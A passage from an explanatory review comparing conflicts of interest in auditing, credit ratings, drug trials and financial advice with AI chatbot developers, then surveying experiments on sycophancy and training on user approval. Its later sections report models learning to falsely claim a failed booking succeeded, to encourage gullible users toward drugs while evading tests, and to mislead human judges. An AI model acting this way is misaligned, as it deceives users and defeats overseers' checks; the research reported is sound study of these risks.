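The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private estimates, which is the hardest result to explain if money causes the bias. Some agents received a fixed $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some depended on the client for further business. With 56 agents spread over three pay schemes and two sides, each group had only about nine, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. But agents on the fixed fee had nothing to gain from a biased estimate, and working for one side was still enough to bias theirs.

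Paying engineers a flat salary would therefore not make them neutral about their employer's product. Partisanship among engineers also doesn't prove a commercial incentive, because university researchers may be just as partial to a model they built themselves. Money can still matter by determining what the sides are. An advertising team exists because advertising brings in revenue, and its members will tend to judge evidence in advertising's favour whether or not they earn a bonus.

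### Seeing the bias in other people

Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, surveyed 105 doctors in training about gifts and other promotions from drug companies. Sixty-one percent said that promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought that other doctors were equally unaffected. These answers can be consistent. If 39% of doctors are influenced, a doctor could be right to claim that he is immune and that some of his colleagues are not. The survey did not measure what anyone prescribed, so it cannot show who was wrong.

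Moore and his co-authors compared how biased people thought they were with how biased they actually were. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their private estimates by $0.89 million on average, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million. Together, these amounts explain only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two sides. The agents acknowledged some bias, rating the influence of their role at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but they underestimated its size. In a third experiment, which used the same company and paid every agent a fixed fee, 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

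Warning people about self-serving bias does not seem to help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that, in their earlier research, telling participants about it changed neither the bias nor the number of settlements. Participants expected the bias in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune. OpenAI's president made a similar appeal when he asked staff to resist pressures that get in the way of the mission.

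A different instruction worked much better. Babcock and colleagues gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards a course grade. Half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, against 35% of the rest, and the two sides' predictions differed by under $5,000 on average, against about $22,000. The sample was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result suggests that people can correct a bias they are unaware of if they have to look for evidence they would otherwise neglect. Before a launch, reviewers could write down the strongest argument that an update harms users, which would probably reduce bias more than a reminder to be objective.

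People are also biased when they judge rules meant to restrain them. A news release from Carnegie Mellon University describes research on how doctors and financial planners judged conflict-of-interest policies for their own profession and for others. The researchers found motivated bias in both groups, especially the planners. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, said the idea came from hearing objections to a hospital's new policy and wondering whether they would sound as ridiculous if they were about a different field.

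These findings make a developer's sincere denial weak evidence. An engineer who says revenue played no part in a decision may be right, but would probably say the same if it had. An admission is not much more useful, because people who admit to some influence still underestimate it. Comparing how insiders and outsiders privately judge the same test results would be more informative.

### From a single judgement to a company

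Most participants in these studies were students or other volunteers who made one decision for a few dollars. None faced punishment for a bad judgement, unlike an auditor who commits fraud. Larger stakes could strengthen the bias but also make people more careful. Moore and his co-authors doubt that these effects would cancel out, because the rewards for pleasing a client are immediate, while the penalties for misconduct are distant and uncertain.

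Experience may not correct this bias. The auditors' years in the job made no difference to their answers. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at twelve American law schools, note that earlier research found self-serving judgements in lawyers as well as law students. Babcock and colleagues argue that a negotiator would need many disappointing verdicts to recognise the bias, and might blame unfair judges instead. AI developers receive even less correction when they seldom find out whether their chatbot's advice was good.

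In 2021 a journal retracted a well-known 2012 paper on dishonesty after other researchers showed that some of its data were fabricated. The paper had reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top. It was not about commissions or assigned roles, but its retraction is a reason to give more weight to results that other laboratories have repeated.

A company also differs from a lone adviser because many people review a product before launch. Adding reviewers reduces independent errors but not a bias they share. If each estimate has a shared bias b and an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average of n estimates is still off by b, while the random error shrinks to σ/√n. Averaging the estimates of a hundred sellers' agents from the Pittsburgh experiment would have given a more precise figure than averaging ten, but it would still have been close to $17.6 million.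 A review corrects a shared bias only if it includes people who do not share it and gives their opinions some weight.

Unlike participants in these experiments, who are assigned a side, employees choose their employer. Someone who joins an AI company may have thought well of its products before joining, so a survey that finds staff more optimistic than outsiders cannot show that the job changed their minds. But an hour-long experiment cannot capture the effect of years of small accommodations. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without noticing. It adds a separate theory, at a level above the individual, for why such conflicts are so pervasive in large accounting firms. The laboratory studies support the account of moral seduction much better than this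 second theory.

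## Field studies of finance and medicine

Unlike laboratory volunteers, bond analysts, medical researchers and financial advisers make judgements for a living, and their mistakes can harm other people's finances or health. Researchers cannot randomly assign these professionals to different payers, so they have looked for other ways to isolate the effect of money. Some compare judgements made under different payers. Others examine how insiders invested their own savings, because people who know a product is bad will usually not buy it.

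### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on these grades, but the large agencies charge the companies whose bonds they grade, just as auditors charge the companies they audit. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970. Its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers.

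In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the years when Moody's charged bond issuers and S&P did not as a natural experiment. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher at first, but the difference disappeared after S&P also began charging issuers.

Moody's is the control, because a change in the economy should affect both agencies' ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rating category is worth one point, and that before the switch Moody's ratings average 7.2 and S&P's average 7.0. A recession then lowers Moody's average to 7.1, while S&P's rises to 7.1. S&P's ratings have risen by only 0.1, but without the switch they would presumably have fallen by 0.1, as Moody's did. The estimated effect of the new fees is therefore 0.2.

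In a 2011 summary of the research, Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category after it began charging issuers in 1974. That lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year at the time. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had simply relaxed its standards in 1974, its other ratings should have risen too.

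Issuer-paid agencies' higher ratings could instead be better informed, because an agency under contract to an issuer may see private information that an outsider would not. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this explanation with data on the same two switches. More optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and these agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default.

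Both explanations can be true. An issuer that opens its books has more reason to point out good news than bad, so an agency can learn a lot from its customers and still be too generous to the best of them. The selective rise fits both explanations, because issuers of doubtful bonds have the most reason to press for a better grade, and private information is also most useful for rating those bonds.

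Much larger errors came later, in the ratings of securities built from mortgages and other loans. Treasury & Risk (2011) reports on a study of 30 years of Moody's data by scholars at three American universities. Among debts with an A rating, no government defaulted, but 1.8% of corporate bonds and 27.2% of the loan-backed securities did. The journal Review of Finance, summarising what appears to be the same research, says that the most optimistic ratings went to whichever kind of debt earned the agencies most. In 2005 the agencies earned 2.5 times as much revenue from structured securities as from corporate bonds. But a single mistaken assumption about housing could also account for many of those defaults, because a fall in house prices hits thousands of mortgage securities together.

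Charging investors instead of issuers does not reliably solve the problem. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they like high-yield bonds with good ratings, and an agency that depends on these investors has a reason to rate such bonds favourably. A chatbot's developer could face a similar incentive if subscribers like agreeable answers.

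### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine offers far more cases. Drug and medical device companies pay for many of the trials that test their products, and researchers have compared those trials with others for decades. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh et al., combined 75 papers making this comparison. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

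Cochrane reports its results as risk ratios, which divide the share of sponsored studies with a given feature by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) for results that favoured the sponsor's product, so if 50 in every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). The data on harms were too limited to show much, with a ratio of 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93).

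Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap. Reviewers of medical trials use a standard checklist for bias, which includes whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether anyone could predict the next assignment, whether patients dropped out, and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these points and better on the last, known as blinding, with a ratio of 1.25.

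A trial can pass every item on the checklist and still favour the sponsor, because the checklist does not cover the choice of question. For instance, a company could test its painkiller against a weak dose of a rival's and run the trial impeccably. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes a review that lists the framing of the question among the ways a sponsor can influence a study, along with its design, conduct and analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. An A/B test that counts return visits can have the same weakness, however carefully the company runs it.

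Sponsored trials could succeed more often without any bias, because trials are expensive and a company that knows its own drugs well will pay to test the promising ones. But Cochrane also found that studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often when the studies were sponsored, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). Choosing promising drugs cannot explain this, because it should improve the results without making the conclusions less likely to match them.

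That last figure rests on only six papers, and its confidence interval nearly reaches 1. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told the press that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review rates its evidence on favourable results as moderate in quality and its evidence on favourable conclusions as low. It is reasonable to believe that sponsorship shifts what researchers conclude, but the 1.27 probably also reflects the companies' choice of which drugs to test.

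The ratings and trials don't show whether the people involved believed their own judgements, so economists have looked for cases where professionals had to make decisions on their own behalf.

### What insiders did with their own money

Estate agents are the best-known case of experts who treat themselves better than their clients. An agent on commission has little reason to hold out for a higher price. Suppose the agent keeps 1.5% of the price, and waiting a few more weeks would raise it by $10,000. The client would gain nearly all of that, and the agent would get $150 for the extra work. An agent selling their own home would keep the whole $10,000.

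Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared real estate agents' sales of their own homes with their sales of clients' homes. After controlling for the house features recorded in their data, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more (about $11,000 on a $300,000 house) and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Agents apparently knew that waiting could bring a higher price, and were more willing to wait when selling their own homes.

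The gap is probably smaller than that. Agents may own nicer houses, or paint them before a sale, and a count of bedrooms misses these differences. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, accounted for them using the written descriptions in property listings. In a 2018 draft covering Atlanta and Phoenix, Liu and colleagues found a premium of 3 to 4% without the descriptions, similar to the earlier one. They then added about 600 informative words and phrases for each city, chosen by a statistical procedure, where Levitt and Syverson had used a list of 61. The premium fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. Phrases about new paint and new appliances were among the best predictors that an agent owned the house.

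Other data suggest that a small premium is real. *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* estimates it at about 1.6%, or $3,200, for sellers with an estate agent's licence, and finds about the same for their spouses, siblings and parents. So agents' knowledge can benefit other people, though not necessarily through better advice on price. The study suggests that agents and their relatives use that knowledge to choose when to sell, while many clients come to an agent only after they have decided to move.

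Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested the common belief that bankers who dealt in mortgages before the 2008 crash knew the housing market was about to collapse and went on selling. They sampled 400 middle managers in securitisation, the business of bundling loans into bonds, mostly from the attendance list of an industry conference in early 2006. They used public records to find which homes each manager had bought and sold, and did the same for 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

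House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. Managers who saw the fall coming could have sold their homes or stopped buying, but in 2005 the managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of about 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was clear, but the gap with the lawyers could have been due to chance. In each year from 2004 to 2006, the managers were also slightly less likely than the analysts to sell a home without replacing it.

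The managers' bonuses had grown, which might have tempted them to buy housing even if they were worried. The analysts are a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose, though by less. The managers also gained nothing from their purchases. Between 2000 and 2010 their portfolios, which Cheng and colleagues modelled as a mixture of housing and cash, returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' portfolios.

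Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse in trading their own homes than managers who bought the securities. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's trading with what that person would have earned by keeping the homes they had in 2000, and the sellers came out 6 percentage points behind the buyers. The sellers had put the securities together, so they should have been the most likely to know if the securities were bad. This pattern resembles the result of the Pittsburgh experiment, in which sellers' agents privately overvalued the company they represented.

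Managers could have bet against housing in ways that do not appear in property records. Their own homes were also far from the subprime market, where people with poor credit borrowed, so a manager might have sold subprime securities in bad faith while trusting house prices in general. Still, the study is good evidence against the idea that most of these managers foresaw a general collapse.

Financial advisers are the closest parallel to a company that gives advice to the public. Many earn commissions on the funds they sell, and critics blame the commissions for advice that costs clients too much. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared Canadian advisers' own portfolios with their clients'. The 2018 version covers 3,276 advisers and nearly half a million clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013.

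Advisers bought the same kinds of funds they recommended. They paid average annual fees of 2.43%, compared with 2.36% for clients. Clients put 1.5% of their money into cheap funds that track an index or follow a fixed plan, and advisers put in 1.2% of theirs. Advisers also traded more often and had a slightly stronger preference for funds that had recently done well. After costs, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than their market exposure would predict.

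Linnainmaa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that advisers held costly funds only as a sales technique, to be able to tell clients "I own it myself". Clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser chose to show it. Advisers invested more like their clients when their own savings were large relative to their clients' savings, although pretending would have cost these advisers more. The funds that advisers bought only for themselves were worse than the ones they shared with clients, and advisers would have earned 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients exactly. More than 400 advisers left the profession during the study, and most of them still held a portfolio at their old firm and kept buying expensive funds, although they no longer had clients to persuade.

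Canadian law requires such advisers to "deal fairly, honestly and in good faith" with clients. Most of the advisers in this study seem to have done so, but their clients still got poor advice. However, in a 2015 version of the study, Linnainmaa and colleagues report that advisers sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves.

### Where a sincere mistake comes from

The estate agents and the advisers may behave so differently partly because the agents learn from their mistakes sooner. An agent who holds out for a better offer finds out within weeks whether it came. An adviser who picks an expensive fund may not know for years whether it was a bad choice, and luck can hide the mistake for most of that time. Convenient beliefs are easier to keep when nothing contradicts them. If that is right, sincere distortion should be most common with credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge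 even after use, such as personal advice from a chatbot.

Buying a product with one's own money shows belief in it, but not where that belief came from. Cheng and colleagues point out that badly designed pay can distort beliefs, and that their results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Because their bonuses depended on rising prices, the managers may have persuaded themselves that prices would keep rising. They may also have relied on the same assumptions as everyone else in their field, in which case a banker on a fixed salary would have made the same mistake. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who weighed all the evidence properly might have missed the bubble.

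One comparison suggests that the managers' position mattered. In a preliminary 2012 version of the study, Cheng and colleagues found that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers. The lawyers also knew the housing market well but did not sell mortgage bonds. However, they may have differed from the managers in many other ways, such as how cautious they were.

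The evidence on advisers is better, because some of them had been clients of the firms before they became advisers. Their investing habits barely changed when they started the job. As clients, they had chased recent winners slightly more and had bought funds that were about as expensive for their type. Some may already have worked at the firm in another job, so they may not all have been outsiders. But if commissions or company training had taught advisers to believe in costly funds, they should have bought costlier funds after they started, and they did not.

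The remaining explanation is selection. Someone who thinks most people should buy a cheap index fund and leave it alone is unlikely to want a career recommending funds, and may struggle to earn a living from one. The advisers in this study were franchisees whom the firms screened only for licences, so they had to attract clients to stay in business. Advisers with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of lasting another year, compared with 81.2% for those with five or fewer. Advisers who held expensive funds themselves had, if anything, more clients than their colleagues.

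A small difference in survival rates can change the prevailing view in a profession even if nobody changes their mind. In an invented example, 1,000 people become financial advisers. All of them give honest advice, and half believe in expensive funds. Each year 90% of the believers stay in business, but only 70% of the sceptics do, because sceptics earn less in commissions. After five years about 295 believers and 84 sceptics are left, so believers make up 78% of the profession.

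Alchian's argument about firms also applies here. Pay can cause bad advice even if it has never influenced any individual adviser's judgement, because it influences who the advisers are. A company can produce the same result through hiring. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that a firm with poor incentives may recruit people who will give sincere but expensive advice, although they do not think this happened at these two firms.

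The effect of a remedy depends on why advisers believe in their advice. Australia and Britain have banned commissions on financial advice, which should help clients whose advisers knowingly recommend worse funds. The ban will do much less for clients whose advisers would buy the same funds for themselves. If such advisers are common because commissions drive sceptics out of business, a ban might still work slowly, by letting more sceptics stay.

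### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Selection probably shapes the staff of AI companies too. People who expect a chatbot to do its users good are more likely to apply for a job building one, and people who come to doubt it are more likely to leave. The company can then end up with a staff of sincere believers without pressuring anyone. Its employees may also use the chatbot every day, as the advisers held their own funds. This shows that they trust it for their own tasks, such as writing code, but those tasks don't test how it advises a lonely teenager.

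Sponsored drug trials are also a close parallel. An AI developer, like a drug company, designs and runs tests of its own product and decides how to describe the results. The trials suggest that careful procedure is not enough to prevent bias, because bias can come from the choice of what to measure.

The comparison with advisers fails in an important respect, because advisers recommend what they believe in, while a chatbot does not pass on its developers' opinions in the same way. When clients in the Canadian study lost their adviser to death or retirement and moved to another, their purchases soon began to match the new adviser's own. A chatbot's behaviour comes from training, which can produce habits that nobody at the company believes in or wants, like the flattery in the earlier example of twenty candidate updates. Developers' sincerity is therefore even weaker evidence about their product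 than an adviser's sincerity is about a fund.

Chatbots also differ from human advisers in scale. The advisers in the study had about 150 clients each, and their advice varied. Clients of the advisers whose own investments did best earned about 1.6 percentage points a year more than clients of those whose investments did worst, so some clients escaped the worst advice by luck. A popular chatbot can give the same slanted advice to hundreds of millions of people, and their friends cannot warn them if they have all asked the same model.

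The rating studies apply better to some AI revenue than to the rest. S&P's new fees came from the companies whose bonds it was grading. A chatbot developer is in that position when an advertiser pays it and a user asks about the advertiser's product, or when a bank pays for a chatbot that discusses the bank's own fees. A subscriber, however, pays the same whatever the chatbot answers. For advertising revenue, search engines and social media, which have sold advertising for decades, are a closer guide than bond ratings.

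Researchers could repeat the 1974 comparison with chatbots. ChatGPT carries advertising and Claude does not, so Claude could serve as the control, as Moody's did. Researchers would need both chatbots' answers to the same questions from before and after the advertising began. They could then check whether ChatGPT's answers had changed more than Claude's, and whether the change was largest on subjects that advertisers pay for. Claude would be a weaker control than Moody's, which kept its fee arrangement throughout the period and graded the same bonds as the other agency. OpenAI and Anthropic replace their models every few months, and a new model can answer differently for reasons unrelated to advertising.

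## Experiments on what users reward and what models learn from it

Subscriptions can distort a chatbot's answers only if some kinds of answer make people more likely to stay subscribed. Researchers have tested this by giving people chatbots that agree with them to different degrees. They have also trained models on an audience's approval and recorded what else changed in the models' behaviour.

### What brings users back

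Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people on questions about how to behave. The models included products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three sets of questions were 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers of the forum had voted that all 2,000 writers were in the wrong.

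On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that appears to be in percentage points. On the requests for advice, for instance, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts, although readers had not sided with the writer in any of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

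These rates count only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user did. The median model gave such an answer for only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so endorsing nearly half of those means it endorsed about a tenth of all the acts. The human comparison may also be harsh. In a 2025 version of the study, Cheng and colleagues explain that the human advice came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, who may be blunter than a friend. But the result on the Reddit posts held up when the researchers used the judgements of online crowdworkers instead.

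The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. They were randomly assigned either a chatbot that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved. The first endorsed users about as often as leading products do. People who talked to it rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply.

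The same people rated the agreeable chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many participants called it "objective" or "fair", so they did not seem to be knowingly choosing flattery over good advice. These results suggest that a company that depends on subscriptions has a commercial reason to keep its chatbot agreeable, although the experiment recorded only people's stated intentions after one conversation.

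Cheng and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people liked a more sycophantic chatbot less, but the two studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one that flattered more, while Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as agreeable as those on the market with one that took the other side. Together, the results suggest that a company would gain nothing by adding flattery but could lose users by removing a lot of it.

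A chatbot might not lose users by being tactful, though. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their experiment therefore shows what users think of a chatbot that disapproves of them, which is harsher than one that asks how the other person might have felt.

Ratings of a real product support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used privacy-preserving software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or wrote a user's romantic messages word for word, including the emojis and the time to send them. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

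But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, and a thumbs-up given at the time would not reflect that. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes scored the riskier of two replies higher.

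### How training magnifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training can strengthen users' preference for agreement. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward signal comes from a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the untrained model's answers that agree with it, and suppose for simplicity that every agreeing answer scores d higher than every correction. If β is the strength of the training, the share after training, p′, follows from

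p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(βd) × p / (1 − p)

Suppose that p is 30% and d is 0.5. After training, the model agrees with the false belief 41% of the time if β is 1 and 76% of the time if β is 4. The raters' taste for agreement is the same in both cases, and only the training is stronger. A model that starts out sure of the facts has some protection. If it initially agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the stronger training would raise that to 7%.

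Real scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement and e^(βr) are positively correlated across the untrained model's answers, where r is an answer's score and β is the strength of training. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. As a result, strong training can increase sycophancy if a few agreeing answers score extremely well, even if corrections score better on average, and a team that checked only the average scores would miss this.

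Money appears nowhere in the proof, so this kind of sycophancy needs no commercial incentive.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy: subtracting a penalty from the score of agreeing answers. In the simplified example, a penalty of 0.5 would leave the model agreeing with the false belief 30% of the time, as before. The remedy is the smallest change to the trained model that stops sycophancy from rising, but it gives up some of the approval the model would otherwise have gained from training. A developer who believes that approval predicts renewals would therefore expect fewer renewals.

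### Competing for a simulated audience

RLHF usually relies on paid raters, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models directly for success in a market. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models had three tasks: turning Amazon descriptions of electronic products into sales pitches, candidates' biographies into campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts.

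For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people then read both, wrote down their reactions and picked one. Each was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini playing a character. El and Zou trained the models on these choices in two ways:

- In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version that most of the audience chose, together with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce more text like that. They threw the other version away.
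- In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each of the twenty people would say about the two versions.

Neither method rewarded lying itself, and the model had instructions to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts of the article.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task. Simulated audiences chose between the trained and the untrained model's text. Gains are measured from an even split of 50%, so a gain of 6 points means the trained model won 56% of the time. A second AI model, GPT-4o, checked every text for misrepresentation or disinformation. The table gives each gain in points, followed by the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged.

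| Task and problem | Model | Flagged before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | +0.08 points; 1.43% | +0.52 points; 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | +6.26 points; 2.41% | +5.93 points; 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | +2.41 points; 6.97% | +3.04 points; 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | +4.16 points; 6.41% | +4.87 points; 6.41% |
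| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | +5.44 points; 3.97% | +7.51 points; 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | +2.82 points; 6.64% | +2.43 points; 5.53% |

Misrepresentation or disinformation rose in five of the six rows. Populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of dangerous acts in the posts, which GPT-4o was also used to detect, rose for both models. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

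The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The abstract also pairs a 7.5-point gain with a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, and those two figures do come from the same setup. In absolute terms, disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

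That increase is too large to be chance, but some of the others could be. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from about 9 pitches to 15, and the model won hardly any more sales. El and Zou report how much their results varied over three runs, but the runs were repeated checks by GPT-4o, so they do not show how much another round of training would have changed the outcome.

The definition of disinformation is also broad. GPT-4o flagged any number not in the source text. One flagged post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78. This factual error could mislead readers, but most people would not call it disinformation.

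Simulated customers may reward things that real ones would not, so El and Zou also showed real people 49 pairs of product descriptions. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly the share the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that the training made the descriptions more appealing to humans, but it does not show that people preferred them for their false claims, because the trained model's descriptions differed in many other ways and most contained no flagged claim.

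The rise in deception depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose again, by averages of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. Training a model to win sales or votes can therefore make it less honest without anyone asking for that, though not reliably.

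Later work is similarly mixed. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents competing for contracts deceived at a rate above 0.84 even when their instructions did not mention deception and before any training on the competition's results, so some of the deception must come from the models or the task. More lying also did not always help the agents win. In longer exchanges, some strong models won 80% of the time when their instructions did not mention deception and 66% when the instructions allowed it.

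*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on agents whose business incentive conflicted with honesty, and found no statistically clear change in their behaviour after 50 training steps. The run was short, and the paper treats the result as only a hint. The study also found that training for honesty made the model lie less often, so developers who look for the problem have some means of reducing it.

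### Manipulation and persuasive mistakes

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reported worse behaviour than *Moloch's Bargain* did later. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, and the model learned to say that it had made the booking.

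In another task, users told the model about a temptation such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users gullible enough to reward the model for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their messages and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

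A developer would normally filter such conversations out of the training data, and Williams and colleagues tested this by having a second AI model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

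The experiment shows what a model can learn if gullible users give a thumbs-up to dangerous advice. Because the researchers invented these users, it cannot show how many such people exist or whether they would respond this way. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, the text nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. They called this motivated reasoning, after the human habit, although such text may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

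*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a second study from the same year, used real people as judges. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards that stood in for human approval. Reward models trained on people's judgements scored the story answers. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people checking code mostly wrote simple tests. The researchers then paid 35 readers and 10 student programmers to decide whether the models' answers were right, with a bonus for correct judgements.

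Training made people approve of the models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. People accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about the stories in one set-up, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and wrote tangled code that passed the tests people tried. Wen and colleagues called this "unintended sophistry" because nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone.

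That label is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, went through the code and found that the set-up had made honest answers nearly impossible. The program cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. Carroll, who was also a lead researcher on the study of gullible users, is not a sceptic about the general danger.

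Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the story task with a newer model, full stories and a reward model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. The result on programs therefore still stands, though the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Even so, Wen and colleagues' figures are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

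Giving the right answer was the easiest way to earn approval when the model could find that answer and the reward model could check it. When neither was possible, training could only make the answers sound more convincing. This resembles the market for credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Training on approval should therefore do the most harm where nobody can check the answer, as with much personal advice.

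### Meta's experiment with real users

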